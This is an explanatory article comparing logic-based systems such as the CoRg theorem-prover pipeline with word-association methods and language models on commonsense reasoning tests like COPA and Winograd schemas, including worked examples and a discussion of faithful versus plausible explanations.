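# Why language models beat logic-based systems at commonsense reasoning, and what is lost in explanation

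## What is commonsense reasoning, and how can a machine do it?

Commonsense reasoning means drawing the everyday conclusions that almost any adult would draw from unstated knowledge of objects, people and events. Researchers in artificial intelligence have wanted machines to do it since the 1950s and have followed two main approaches. In one, people write knowledge down as formulas of mathematical logic, and a program derives answers from them. In the other, a program learns regularities from large amounts of text. The current form of this second approach is the language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Language models overtook logic-based systems on the standard tests in 2018 and 2019. Unlike a language model, however, a logic-based system that reaches an answer also produces a derivation that a person can follow line by line.

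### Everyday conclusions and the knowledge behind them

The usual examples of commonsense reasoning sound trivial. In *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence* (2015), Davis and Marcus ask the reader to imagine a six-foot person holding a two-foot person, where the two are father and son. Everyone knows that the taller one is the father. Similarly, if someone says they stuck a pin into a carrot and that, after the pin came out, "it had a hole", we understand that "it" is the carrot.

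*Recent Advances in Natural Language Inference* (Storks, Gao and Chai, 2019) gives a longer example from Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of the field. Jack needs money, shakes his piggy bank, and is disappointed when it makes no sound. Readers see at once that the bank is empty, using facts the story doesn't mention: piggy banks hold coins, coins are metal, and metal rattles inside a container.

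*Toward a New Science of Common Sense* (Brachman and Levesque, 2021) defines common sense as the ability to use ordinary, experiential knowledge effectively to pursue ordinary, practical goals. *Logical Formalizations of Commonsense Reasoning* (Davis, 2017) describes commonsense knowledge as roughly what a typical seven-year-old knows about time, space, physical things, other people and society, excluding whatever schools teach explicitly.

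People leave such knowledge unsaid because their listeners already have it, which makes it hard to give to a machine, whichever approach its builders take. Experts who try to write it down must first notice it, and Davis and Marcus point out that people have put little of it into words and cannot observe their own reasoning with it. A program that learns from text cannot count on finding it there, as *Dimensions of Commonsense Knowledge* (2021) notes. For example, very few texts mention that a robot waiter should not serve wine in a glass with a dead cockroach at the bottom.

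Commonsense conclusions are also rarely certain. The larger of the two people could be the grown son of an extremely small father. *Current and Future Challenges in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (2023), a report on the logic-based field, describes such conclusions as tentative, based on the best available information and sometimes on the absence of information. Formal logic is hard to apply to this kind of reasoning because it developed around mathematical proof, where conclusions are certain.

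### Knowledge as formulas

John McCarthy proposed the logical programme in 1959 in *Programs with Common Sense*, which described a program he called the advice taker. People would tell it things in a formal language, and it would work out what followed. McCarthy held that a program has common sense if it deduces for itself a wide enough range of the immediate consequences of what it is told and what it already knows. The facts and rules such a program starts from are its axioms, everything it stores is its knowledge base, and the part that searches for derivations is a theorem prover.

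Most of this work uses first-order logic, also called the predicate calculus. One axiom shows nearly all of its machinery. Davis gives it for a "blocks world", a table with toy blocks on it:

∀x ∀t [ Clear(x, t) ⇔ ( x = Table ∨ ¬∃b On(b, x, t) ) ]

The formula means "For every thing x and every time t, x is clear at t if and only if x is the table, or there exists no b such that b is on x at t." *Clear* and *On* are predicates, symbols that stand for a property of things or a relation between them. The sign ∀ means "for all", ∃ means "there exists", ⇔ means "if and only if", ∨ means "or", and ¬ means "not".

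If we add the fact that block A is on block B at time 0, the prover can substitute B for x and 0 for t. Something is on B, and B is not the table, so B is not clear. Another of Davis's axioms allows a person to put one block on another only when both are clear, so nobody can put block C on block B at time 0. The derivation lists the formulas used at each step, and a reader who knows what the symbols stand for can tell what every formula means for the blocks. The derivation also needs an axiom stating that block B and the table are different things, which no child would think to mention. Without that axiom, the prover could not conclude that B is not clear.

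### Rules with exceptions

Raymond Reiter's *On Reasoning by Default* (1978) uses the example of birds that fly and penguins that don't to show where first-order logic fails. If a knowledge base contains "all birds fly", "all penguins are birds" and "no penguin flies", adding a single penguin makes it contradictory, and classical logic can derive any statement from a contradiction. Listing the exceptions in the rule, as in "every bird that is not a penguin, an ostrich or a fledgling flies", removes the contradiction. But people who know only that Tweety is a bird still conclude that Tweety flies, while a program using this rule cannot, because it has no information with which to prove that Tweety is not one of the exceptions.

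Reiter's alternative was the default rule, which has the form "In the absence of any information to the contrary, assume...". As Davis presents it, the program draws a conclusion γ when it has a known fact α and cannot disprove a condition β. Given that Tweety is a bird, for example, the program infers that she flies unless it can prove that she does not. If it is then told that Tweety is a penguin, it withdraws the conclusion. Reiter (1979), in *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, therefore treats such conclusions as beliefs that later observations may overturn.

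In ordinary deduction, whatever follows from a set of premises still follows when someone adds more premises. Logicians call this property monotonicity, and they call logics with defaults non-monotonic because they lack it. Defaults are very convenient. In Reiter's example, a traveller who sees no direct flight from Vancouver to New York on an airline's schedule assumes there is none, so the airline does not have to list all the flights it does not run.

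Defaults can also conflict, and the logic alone may not resolve the conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) discusses the best-known case, in which Quakers are by and large pacifists, Republicans by and large are not, and Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. A rule about a narrower class can take precedence, as "penguins do not fly" does over "birds fly", but neither rule about Nixon is narrower than the other. A cautious system draws no conclusion about his pacifism, while a bold one keeps both conclusions as candidates. The system's builder has to choose between these policies.

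Much of the logical programme was theory about small domains like the blocks world. Some researchers aimed for broader coverage. The largest such project was Cyc, a knowledge base that Doug Lenat's team began writing by hand in 1984.

### Regularities in text

The statistical programme starts from the observation that people who write about the world leave traces of how it works, even when they never state the rule. Stories that mention a dropped hammer mention hurt toes more often than stories in general do. Gordon, Bejan and Sagae (2011), in *Commonsense Causal Reasoning Using Millions of Personal Stories*, took this quite literally. They collected stories from weblogs and compared several ways of using them to answer questions about cause and effect. The best was a simple count-based score, pointwise mutual information:

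PMI(x, y) = log [ P(x, y) / ( P(x) · P(y) ) ]

Here P(x, y) is the probability that the words x and y occur near each other, and P(x) · P(y) is what that probability would be if the two words occurred independently. If "hammer" and "toe" occurred together ten times as often as chance predicts, the ratio would be 10 and the score positive. A program can then choose the proposed cause whose words score higher with the words of the effect.

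Word association of this kind works surprisingly often but fails on some harder sentences. In June 2015, Davis and Marcus tried Google Translate on "The electrician is working" and "The telephone is working". German uses different verbs for labouring and for functioning, and the program chose correctly both times, presumably because each German verb often appears close to the right noun. But it translated "The electrician that came to fix the telephone is working" with the verb for functioning, which is wrong for an electrician.

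A language model is a neural network trained on text to assign probabilities to the next word or word piece. It differs from a table of word pairs in that it takes the preceding text into account, in order, instead of two words at a time. The probability of a whole passage is then a product:

P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) · P(w₂ | w₁) · … · P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of a word given everything before it. In training, an algorithm goes through the text and adjusts the network's parameters, which are numbers, to give a higher probability to the word that actually came next. After "he dropped a hammer on his foot and broke his", a well-trained model gives "toe" a much higher probability than "sock", even though nobody has written an axiom about hammers.

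*From Data to Commonsense Reasoning* (Krause and Stolzenburg, 2024) reports that GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, has 175 billion of these numbers, or parameters. According to Davis, a reader can say what a formula asserts, but people can match a single parameter to an intelligible feature of the world only occasionally, and by luck. They can rarely, if ever, find a general rule in the network.

### Two tests

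To compare the programmes, researchers needed questions that people find easy and that do not favour either method. Two tests recur throughout the literature.

The Choice of Plausible Alternatives (COPA), a test from 2011, has 1,000 questions, half for development and half for testing. Each question gives a premise and two alternatives, and asks which alternative is more plausible. In one example from Gordon's *Choice of Plausible Alternatives (COPA)*, the premise is "The man broke his toe", and the question is whether this happened because he got a hole in his sock or because he dropped a hammer on his foot. Random guessing would score 50% on average. The wrong alternative need not be impossible, so COPA tests tentative conclusions rather than strict deduction.

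A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in a word or two, and that difference changes what a pronoun refers to. *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, 2012) proposed a test made of such sentences as an alternative to the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation. Its first example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." The machine has to decide whether "it" refers to the trophy or the suitcase. The answer is the trophy, but changing "big" to "small" changes the answer to the suitcase.

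"The Winograd Schema Challenge" sets three conditions for a proper schema. A human reader should resolve the pronoun so easily that the ambiguity goes unnoticed. Simple restrictions on which words go together should not be enough to resolve it. This rules out "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant", since pills cannot be pregnant and a program could ignore the rest of the sentence. The schema should also be "Google-proof", meaning that no obvious statistical test over a large body of text reliably gives the answer. A racecar that zooms past a school bus "because it was going so fast" fails this condition because racecars and speed occur together too often in text, so a delivery truck is a better choice.

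Because "big" and "small" appear in similar surroundings, a program that relies on which words tend to occur together should do no better than chance on the pair. Levesque and colleagues added the proviso that the answers had not yet appeared on the web. They thought the knowledge-based approach was most likely to succeed, but if statistics over large amounts of text worked better, they wrote, "so be it". Roemmele and Gordon (2024), two of COPA's creators, later wrote that large language models excel at commonsense questions.

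### Answers, justifications and explanations

Both tests grade only the answer. The right answer to the trophy question is "the trophy", and random guessing would be correct half the time.

A *justification* is a set of premises and steps that supports an answer and that a person can check. A justification for the trophy answer could start from the premise that an object fits in a container only if it is smaller than the space inside. If it does not fit, either the object is too big or the container is too small. The sentence describes something as too big, so that thing must be the object, which is the trophy.

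People often settle for a *plausible explanation*, one that they find convincing whether or not it describes what the system did. Krause and Stolzenburg asked people to rate the explanations that GPT-3.5 gave for its answers to commonsense questions, and 66% of participants rated them good or excellent. These ratings measure readers' opinions of the explanations and are weak evidence even that the answers are right. In the same work, GPT-3.5 got 12 of 30 medical questions wrong, but Krause and Stolzenburg found all 30 answers plausible and supported with plenty of detail.

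A *faithful explanation* correctly describes what caused the system's answer. Suppose one program always picks whichever thing the sentence mentions first, and a second program adds a paragraph about the sizes of objects and containers. When asked what is too big, the two programs together give the right answer, a sound justification and a plausible explanation, but the paragraph has nothing to do with why the first program picked the trophy. The faithful explanation is that the sentence mentions the trophy first, which is no reason to believe the answer. If "big" were changed to "small", the program would still answer "the trophy", which would be wrong.

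Discussions of explainable AI tend to confuse explanations that are faithful to how a system works with explanations that are merely easy to understand. Krause and Stolzenburg adopt a definition on which an explainable system "produces details or reasons to make its functioning clear or easy to understand". An account of the system's functioning has to be faithful, but an explanation can be easy to understand without being faithful. Their questionnaire could only test whether explanations were easy to understand.

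### The supposed trade-off

A theorem prover's derivation seems to be both a justification and a faithful explanation, since the prover reached its answer through those steps. But accuracy is a problem. Krause and Stolzenburg describe an earlier effort that combined a prover, which derives new knowledge "in an explainable way", with large stores of background knowledge and a neural network. It hardly improved on the baseline. Language models are accurate, but according to Krause and Stolzenburg they contain no explicit logical rules that would allow an explicit reasoning process. Storks and colleagues wrote in 2019 that it was still debated how much real progress the neural systems' high scores represented, because the systems could not be explained and the test data contained statistical biases.

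Some people who accept these observations don't think anything important has been lost. Krause and Stolzenburg themselves expect language models to supply helpful explanations after the fact. Pessimists must also assume that language models are accurate and hard to understand for the same reason. On this view, people can read a knowledge base because people had to write it, which is also why it is always too small. A language model has broader knowledge because it encodes what it learns from text in billions of numbers, which nobody can read. Gaining breadth would then mean losing readability. This claim would fail if the old proofs explained less than they appeared to, if researchers could recover a language model's actual reasons, or if a combined system had both broad knowledge and derivations for its answers.

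## How does each kind of system answer the same question?

The first problem in COPA gives the premise "My body cast a shadow over the grass" and asks what caused it. The alternatives are "The sun was rising" and "The grass was cut". People pick the sun at once, although neither sentence follows from the premise. A streetlamp could have cast the shadow, and somebody may well have cut the grass that morning. So a system has to rank two possible answers using knowledge that isn't in any of the three sentences.

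Researchers at the Harz University of Applied Sciences and the University of Koblenz developed CoRg (short for Cognitive Reasoning), a system that tried this with a theorem prover. Siebert and Stolzenburg (2019) used the shadow problem as their example in *CoRg*, so we can follow it through the system.

### From sentence to formula

A theorem prover cannot read English. CoRg first passes each sentence to KNEWS, a program that parses it, decides which sense each word has, and writes the result in first-order logic. Schon, Siebert and Stolzenburg (2019), in *Using ConceptNet to Teach Common Sense to an Automated Theorem Prover*, print the formula for "The sun was rising":

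∃A ( sun(A) ∧ ∃B ( r1Actor(B, A) ∧ rise(B) ) )

The sign ∧ means "and". The formula means that there is a thing A that is a sun, and an event B that is a rising, with A as its actor. Treating the rising as a thing in its own right lets other formulas specify its time, place or cause. However, the formula does not record that the sun rose in the past, or that "the sun" is the one sun we all know.

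KNEWS does the same for the premise and for "The grass was cut". The prover treats words such as *sun* and *shadow* only as symbols. If we replaced *shadow* with *p17* in every formula, the derivations would work exactly as before. Any connection between the sun and shadows has to come from axioms.

CoRg gets its first axioms from WordNet, a database of English that groups words with the same meaning into sets and links each set to broader and narrower ones. A word with several senses belongs to several sets, so the system has to determine whether "cast" refers to throwing, choosing actors or making a shadow. It can then turn the links from the right set into formulas. For a problem about a frozen pond, CoRg produced ∀x ( pond(x) → lake(x) ), which means that if something is a pond, it is a lake. This is good enough for most purposes. The WordNet sets also serve as a common vocabulary, because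 other knowledge bases use different names for the same things but many list the matching WordNet set.

### What the prover derives

The other axioms came from Adimen-SUMO, a general-purpose knowledge base in first-order logic with around 8,000 axioms. CoRg's developers did not write any for the shadow problem because, as *Modeling Associative Reasoning Processes* (2022) explains in describing later work with the same prover, a system for problems from any domain cannot rely on axioms that somebody has to adjust for each example. Instead, CoRg selects axioms automatically, based on which symbols they share with the problem and how common those symbols are. Researchers are still working on this kind of selection. In *Beyond LLM-Guided Common-Sense Reasoning for Natural Language Understanding* (2025), Bayerkuhnlein, Britz and Wolter got a prover to derive 547 of 1,000 test statements from Adimen-SUMO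 with their best method.

The selected axioms and the formula for one sentence then go to a theorem prover called Hyper. Provers like Hyper work by refutation. To show that a conclusion Q follows from a set of formulas F, they add the negation ¬Q to F and look for a contradiction. Hyper records the search as a tree. Each step adds facts to a branch, and an axiom that allows several possibilities splits the branch into one for each. A branch closes when it contains a contradiction, and if every branch closes, Q follows from F.

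*Consciousness and Automated Reasoning* (Barthelmeß, Furbach and Schon, 2020) shows such a tree for another COPA sentence, "The dog chewed on a bone." At one point the tree splits in two. On the left branch the bone is a plant, which contradicts an axiom that nothing is both a bone and a plant, so the branch closes. On the right branch the dog is a carnivore, and Hyper finds no contradiction, so the branch stays open. This branch also contains the facts that the dog is an animal, that it eats, and that the bone is dog food. The facts on the open branch form a *partial model*, a description of a situation in which they are all true.

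CoRg relies on these partial models instead of proofs. It runs Hyper three times, once for the premise and once for each alternative, and collects the facts it derives each time. Relying on proofs was impractical. Barthelmeß and colleagues report that when people used Hyper to answer questions, it very rarely found a proof within the limits they set, and usually ran out of time with a branch still open.

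For the rising sun, the model includes these two facts:

sun(sk0)
is_instance(sk0, astronomicalBody)

Hyper generates the name *sk0* for the thing that KNEWS labeled A. The second fact classifies it as an astronomical body. That is correct, and a reader could trace it to its axioms, but it doesn't help us infer a shadow on the grass.

### The axioms a complete derivation would need

WordNet and Adimen-SUMO mostly classify things, so Schon and colleagues proposed adding ConceptNet, a large network of everyday facts that people wrote in good part by hand. It stores facts as triples, and some of them are hard to find anywhere else, such as the triple stating that snoring involves annoying your spouse. Schon and colleagues picked out four triples that bear on the shadow problem and translated them into axioms:

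∀x ( sun(x) → ∃y ( causes(x, y) ∧ light(y) ) )
∀x ( shadow(x) → ∃y ( atlocation(x, y) ∧ light(y) ) )
∀x ( shadow(x) → ∃y ( atlocation(x, y) ∧ ground(y) ) )
∀x ( grass(x) → ∃y ( atlocation(x, y) ∧ ground(y) ) )

In English, the axioms are that every sun causes some light, every shadow is located at some light and at some ground, and all grass is located at some ground. The sun and shadow axioms both contain *light*, but a prover can't use it to link the sun to the shadow because it can only apply these axioms from left to right. From sun(sk0) it derives that there is some light, and then it stops, because no axiom has *light* on the left.

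Schon and colleagues suggest adding a reversed axiom for each link. For light and shadow it would be:

∀x ( light(x) → ∃y ( maysituate(x, y) ∧ shadow(y) ) )

With this axiom, a prover gets from the sun to a shadow in two steps that a reader can inspect. The sun, sk0, causes a light, sk1, and that light may situate a shadow, sk2.

Unfortunately, the derivation proves much less than it seems to. The shadow sk2 is just some shadow or other. Nothing connects it to anyone's body or to the grass. The reversed axiom is also far too generous, since it supplies a shadow for every light there is, including light in an empty sky. A derivation that actually reached the premise would need an axiom about how shadows form, perhaps like this one:

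∀l ∀b ∀g [ light(l) ∧ opaque(b) ∧ surface(g) ∧ blocks(b, l, g) → ∃s ( shadow(s) ∧ casts(b, s) ∧ on(s, g) ) ]

The prover would need an axiom stating that if an opaque thing b blocks a light l from reaching a surface g, then b casts a shadow on g. It would also need axioms stating that human bodies are opaque and that grass provides a surface. It would then need the fact that the speaker's body was between the sun and the grass. No knowledge base could contain this fact, because it concerns one particular morning. A reader makes a reasonable guess that it is true. The program would have to guess it too, and also assume, by a default rule, that there were no thick clouds.

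Even with all this in place, the prover would still have to reject the cut grass. Its failure to derive a shadow from cut grass is weak evidence, because a prover with an incomplete knowledge base fails to derive many true things. It usually fails for both alternatives, and then it has no basis for choosing between them. Barthelmeß and colleagues make a related point about the dog with the bone. "The dog is content" is a likelier consequence than "The dog is injured", but neither follows logically, so a prover that looks only for logical consequences treats them alike.

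The four triples were also selected by hand. In ConceptNet, *sun* has 637 incoming and 1,000 outgoing links, and *shadow* has 399 incoming and 626 outgoing. A program that isn't given the answer has to find the useful links among these.

### A neural network makes the choice

CoRg therefore ends with a small neural network that can select an answer without proving it. The network compares the model of the premise with the model of each alternative and estimates how well the two fit.

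A simpler comparison, counting the words that two models share, would choose the wrong answer, "The grass was cut." With the four ConceptNet axioms, the model of the premise contains *shadow* and *grass*, and the prover adds *light* and *ground*. The model of "The sun was rising" contains *sun*, *rise* and *light*, so it shares one word with the premise's model. The model of "The grass was cut" contains *grass*, *cut* and *ground*, so it shares two. Siebert and Stolzenburg tried a different simple baseline, in which they averaged the numerical representations of the words in each text and measured the distance between the averages. It did no better than guessing.

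CoRg has to turn the models into numbers before the network can compare them. It first reduces each model to its words. The facts sun(sk0) and is_instance(sk0, astronomicalBody) become little more than "sun" and "astronomical body", and the name sk0, which showed that both facts concern the same thing, disappears. Schon and colleagues planned to use this structure in later versions. Siebert and Stolzenburg report that the models often had millions of entries, many of them redundant, which was a practical reason for cutting so much.

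CoRg then looks up each remaining word in a table of *word embeddings*. An embedding is a list of numbers, here 300, chosen so that words with similar meanings have similar lists. The network processes the sequences of embeddings for the premise and one alternative, each forwards and backwards. It then combines the two by multiplying matching numbers and adding up the results, which gives high values where the texts have features in common. Further layers reduce these values to two numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. One of them measures how well the alternative fits the premise.

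Suppose the network gives the rising sun a fit of 0.58 and the cut grass 0.47 (these numbers are invented). The two don't have to add up to 1, because the network scores each alternative separately. CoRg chooses the sun because its score is higher. The network learned this scoring from COPA's 500 development questions, which Siebert and Stolzenburg considered far too few.

The pipeline thus uses a prover in the middle but makes its final choice statistically. We can trace any derived fact to the axioms that produced it, but to explain why one score is 0.58 and the other 0.47, we have only the weights of a neural network.

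### Counting words

The statistical route starts with texts and leaves out the formulas. In its simplest version it scores pairs of words by their pointwise mutual information (PMI), which we can compute directly from counts. Suppose we divide a collection of texts into N short stretches, or windows. If n(x) is the number of windows that contain the word x, and n(x, y) the number that contain both x and y, then

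PMI(x, y) = log₂ [ N · n(x, y) / ( n(x) · n(y) ) ]

The counts in this example are invented. Suppose that 1,000 of 1,000,000 windows contain "shadow" and 5,000 contain "sun". By chance, we would expect 1,000 · 5,000 / 1,000,000 = 5 windows to contain both. If 50 do, the ratio is 10 and the score is log₂ 10, or about 3.3. A score of 0 means that two words occur together as often as expected by chance, and a negative score means that they occur together less often.

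To rank the answers, a program computes this score for each word of the premise paired with each word of an alternative, and takes the average. Keeping only "shadow" and "grass" from the premise, the invented scores could look like this:

| Premise word | sun | rise | grass | cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| shadow | 3.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| grass | 1.0 | 0.0 | (same word) | 3.0 |

"The sun was rising" gets (3.3 + 1.0 + 1.0 + 0.0) / 4, or about 1.3. "The grass was cut" gets (1.0 − 1.0 + 3.0) / 3, or 1.0, if we leave out the pairing of "grass" with itself. The program answers correctly that the sun was rising.

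The margin is thin, though. Most of the score for the wrong answer comes from "grass" and "cut", which occur together because people mow lawns. If the texts contained more about gardening and the score for this pair rose from 3.0 to 5.0, the wrong answer would average about 1.7 and win, even though nothing about shadows had changed. COPA's writers deliberately wrote wrong alternatives that would be hard for methods that rely purely on association to reject. Luo, Sha and colleagues, in *Commonsense Causal Reasoning between Short Texts*, describe the same difficulty in a question about knocking on a neighbour's door. The neighbour is more likely to invite the visitor in than to leave her house, but "door" and "house" occur together very often, which favours the wrong answer.

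Real systems differ in what they count and how they combine the scores. *SemEval-2012 Task 7* (Gordon, Kozareva and Roemmele, 2012) reports that the 2011 system that used weblog stories worked best with a window of 25 words. Goodwin, Rink and colleagues (2012), in *UTDHLT*, used windows of 100 words in news articles, counted two-word phrases as well as single words, and kept only the highest score for each alternative instead of the average. In one of their examples, the premise is "The girl wanted to wear earrings", and the system must choose whether she then got her ears pierced or got a tattoo. The highest-scoring pair was "wear earrings" with "pierced ears" (−10.9) for the first alternative and "wear earrings" with "tattoo" (−12.8) for the second. Both scores are negative because their way of counting artificially lowered the joint probabilities, but only the order matters, so the system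 chose the pierced ears. The word "girl" on its own favored the tattoo, scoring −14.9 with "tattoo" and −15.7 with "pierced ears", but it did not affect the result because the system used only the highest score for each alternative.

The PMI formula above does not distinguish causes from effects. PMI(sun, shadow) equals PMI(shadow, sun), so the score would be the same if the question were what the sunrise had resulted in. The weblog system used a version that takes word order into account, as Luo and colleagues explain, because people telling a story tend to mention a cause before its effect. Web pages in general may not follow that order. In 2016, Luo and colleagues therefore replaced ordinary co-occurrence with pairs that they found in explicitly causal phrases, such as "A caused B" or "B because of A". They searched about 10 terabytes of web text with 53 such patterns. For a word i on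 the cause side and a word j on the effect side, they then computed two strengths:

CS_nec(i, j) = P(i, j) / ( P(i)^α · P(j) )
CS_suf(i, j) = P(i, j) / ( P(i) · P(j)^α )

If α were 1, CS_nec and CS_suf would both equal the ratio inside the PMI logarithm, but counted over causal pairs. Luo and colleagues set α to 0.66, so the two scores differ. CS_nec is high when the effect rarely appears without that cause, as with rainfall and flooding. CS_suf is high when the cause is usually enough to produce the effect, as with "sunrise" and "light", one of their top pairs.

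That pair is very close to the ConceptNet axiom that a sun causes light, and it leaves the same gap between light and a shadow. A prover could chain two axioms to close the gap if it had them, whereas a score for pairs of words only helps if texts also connect sunrises and shadows directly. They probably do for a common scene like this one.

### Comparing the probabilities of sentences

A language model doesn't have to rely on word pairs, because it assigns a probability to a whole sentence in order. *A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning* (Trinh and Le, 2018) uses these probabilities to answer Winograd schemas without a knowledge base or training on solved examples. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", the program replaces "it" with "the trophy" and then with "the suitcase", and a language model computes the probability of each resulting sentence.

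Suppose the sentence consists of the words w₁ to wₙ and the pronoun is word number k. Trinh and Le score a candidate c in two ways:

Score_full(c) = P(w₁, …, wₖ₋₁, c, wₖ₊₁, …, wₙ)
Score_partial(c) = P(wₖ₊₁, …, wₙ | w₁, …, wₖ₋₁, c)

The full score is the probability of the entire sentence. The partial score is the probability of only the words that follow the candidate, given everything up to and including the candidate. For the trophy, the partial score is the probability of "is too big" after "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because the trophy".

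We can see how the two differ by splitting up the full score:

Score_full(c) = P(w₁, …, wₖ₋₁) · P(c | w₁, …, wₖ₋₁) · Score_partial(c)

The first factor is the same for both candidates. The second measures how likely the candidate is to come next, before the model has reached the words that settle the question, and it can lead to the wrong answer. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that after "because" the model gives "the suitcase" a probability of 0.03 and "the trophy" 0.01, perhaps because the suitcase was mentioned more recently. Suppose also that "is too big" has a probability of 0.02 after the suitcase and 0.04 after the trophy. Leaving out the shared factor, the full score is 0.03 · 0.02 = 0.0006 for the suitcase and 0.01 · 0.04 = 0.0004 for the trophy, so the program answers "the suitcase". The partial score is 0.02 for the suitcase and 0.04 for the trophy, which gives the correct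 answer, "the trophy".

Trinh and Le found real cases of this. In the sentence "Paul tried to call George on the phone, but he wasn't available," full scoring took "he" to mean Paul, and partial scoring took it to mean George. Partial scoring generally did better in their experiments, although full scoring did better on one set of 60 questions.

Their problems all involved pronouns, so the shadow question needs some adaptation. We can put each alternative in front of the premise and score only the premise:

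P("my body cast a shadow over the grass" | "The sun was rising, so")
P("my body cast a shadow over the grass" | "The grass was cut, so")

This is the partial method with a whole sentence as the candidate. It scores the same words in both lines, so it doesn't matter if one alternative is longer or contains rarer words than the other.

Trinh and Le also examined which words account for the difference between two candidates. For each scored word, they divided its probability after one candidate by its probability after the other. The product of these ratios decides the answer. For the shadow question, with the probability after the sun as the numerator, invented ratios might be 1.0 for "my body", 4.0 for "cast", 1.2 for "a shadow" and 0.5 for "over the grass". Their product, 2.4, is greater than 1, so the model chooses the sun.

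The ratio for "a shadow" is small because the model gives "shadow" a high probability after "my body cast a", whatever came before. Mentioning the sun makes most of its difference one word earlier. "Over the grass" counts against the sun because the other text has already mentioned grass. This is the gardening trap again, but here the model can weigh the repeated word against the rest of the sentence, taking word order into account. How well it does so depends on what the network has learned, and the method has no separate step that deals with light, bodies or shadows.

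### Writing out the reasons first

A user of a current model can type in the question with both alternatives and ask for an answer, instead of building sentences and comparing their probabilities. The model still assigns probabilities to the next word piece. A program picks a likely piece, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further using answers that people or automatic checks have graded, so its probabilities no longer reflect only what usually comes next on a web page.

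Many current models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before the final answer. Here is an invented example for the shadow question: "A shadow forms where something blocks light. The rising sun is a strong light low in the sky, so a person standing on a lawn would cast a long shadow. Cutting the grass doesn't produce any light. The cause is that the sun was rising."

This text includes a general principle about blocked light and a guess that the person was standing on the lawn, both of which the prover lacked. The model produced them piece by piece, as likely continuations of the question. It did not look them up in a list of axioms, and nobody selected them for it.

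The chain of thought can affect the answer because everything the model has written becomes part of what it reads next. If q is the question, r the reasoning and a the answer, the model first produces r with probability P(r | q), and then a with probability P(a | q, r). Over many runs, the probability of an answer is

P(a | q) = Σᵣ P(r | q) · P(a | q, r)

where Σᵣ means adding up over every text r that the model could write. Suppose, with invented numbers, that only two are possible. In 95% of runs the model writes the text about blocked light, after which it answers "the sun" with probability 0.99. In the other 5% it writes that the premise and the second alternative are both about grass, and then the probability of "the sun" falls to 0.30. Overall it answers "the sun" with probability 0.95 · 0.99 + 0.05 · 0.30, or about 0.96. A user who asks once sees only one of the two texts.

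A language model may well answer a question this easy correctly without writing anything first. Writing helps more when an answer depends on several intermediate results, because the model can write each one down and reread it later. A prover also builds on its earlier results. Unlike a language model, which can write any sentence, it adds a fact only if that fact follows by a rule of inference from formulas it already has.

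### What is left for a reader

After CoRg answers, a reader can inspect the three formulas, the selected axioms, the facts Hyper derived and the axioms it used for each. Schon and colleagues hoped to build explanations from the inferences behind the chosen answer. In the shadow problem, one of those inferences is that the sun is an astronomical body. This is valid, but it would be equally valid if the right answer had been the cut grass. The network chose the answer, using the words in the models but not the steps that produced them.

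Word counting provides a complete and faithful explanation of how it reached its answer. Anyone with the table of scores can redo the calculation and see that "sun" and "shadow" decided the answer. But the table doesn't justify that answer. That two words occur together ten times as often as chance predicts is a fact about texts, and it doesn't explain how the sun makes a shadow.

Trinh and Le's method gives the reader two probabilities and a ratio for each word. In the Winograd schemas, the word that should decide the answer, such as "big", had one of the two highest ratios in 97 of 133 cases. The ratios show which words made the difference for the model but not why, and the reason lies somewhere in the network's parameters.

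The chain of thought is the only one of these records that contains an argument from the sun to the shadow on the grass. A reader who knows how shadows work can check each sentence without training in logic, and in that respect it is a better justification than anything CoRg derived. But the answer came from the probability P(a | q, r), which the network computed from the question and the reasoning together. That computation doesn't require the answer to follow from the reasoning, so the same network could have written the paragraph about blocked light and then answered that the grass was cut.

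## How have the two scored on the same tests?

Researchers have rarely tested a logic-based system and a language model side by side. Most of the evidence comes from separate attempts at COPA and Winograd schemas, which used very different amounts of training data and human help. Language models score much higher on both tests. The size of the gap depends on which logic-based scores are compared, because the highest ones come from selected questions or from knowledge that people wrote specifically for the test.

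### COPA

Siebert, Schon and Stolzenburg (2019), in *Commonsense Reasoning Using Theorem Proving and Machine Learning*, tested CoRg on COPA's 500 test questions and set its score beside earlier ones:

| System | Score |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% |
| Word association, baseline | 58.8% |
| Word association in weblog stories (2011) | 65.4% |
| CoRg, with the theorem prover | 52.51% |
| CoRg's network on the plain sentences, without logic | 55.57% |
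| OpenAI's pretrained language model | 78.6% |

CoRg's score of 52.51% is an average over 30 runs. In each run, Siebert and colleagues trained seven networks from different random starting points and combined their answers. The runs scored between 49.30% and 56.10%. Averaging them reduces the effect of luck in the training but not luck in the questions, since every run used the same 500. Random guessing on 500 questions would score between 45.6% and 54.4% about 95% of the time, so we can't distinguish CoRg's score from guessing.

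During development, Siebert and colleagues repeatedly trained CoRg's network on 450 of COPA's development questions and tested it on the other 50. It averaged 98.4% on the questions it had seen and 50.2% on those it had not, because it had memorised answers without learning anything that carried over. The network was easily large enough to memorise them, since Siebert and colleagues put even the smallest version at about a million units, compared with 1,000 training examples (two per question, one for each alternative).

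Scores on the 50-question checks ranged from 30% to 72%, with the lowest almost as far below chance as the highest was above it. Luck explains both extremes because each check had so few questions, though Siebert and colleagues took the high scores as a sign that the approach could work in principle.

The memorising also limits what we can conclude about logic from CoRg's low score, because a network that fails to generalise may not benefit from derived facts even when they are good. A more informative comparison is with the same network, trained on the same questions but given the plain sentences as input. That version scored about three points higher, or 15 questions, so the prover's facts brought no gain. The difference is too small to show that the logic did harm, and Siebert and colleagues cautioned that it might not be a general trend.

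Siebert and colleagues blamed too little training data and missing background knowledge. Another of their experiments gives some support to the first cause, the lack of training data. In the Story Cloze Test, a system reads four sentences of a story and picks the better of two endings. With 3,744 of these problems available, the network reached 70.17% on plain text, against a baseline of 59.5%. The longer texts may also have made the problems easier. OpenAI's model scored 86.5% on the same test. Siebert and colleagues had not yet run the prover on the stories.

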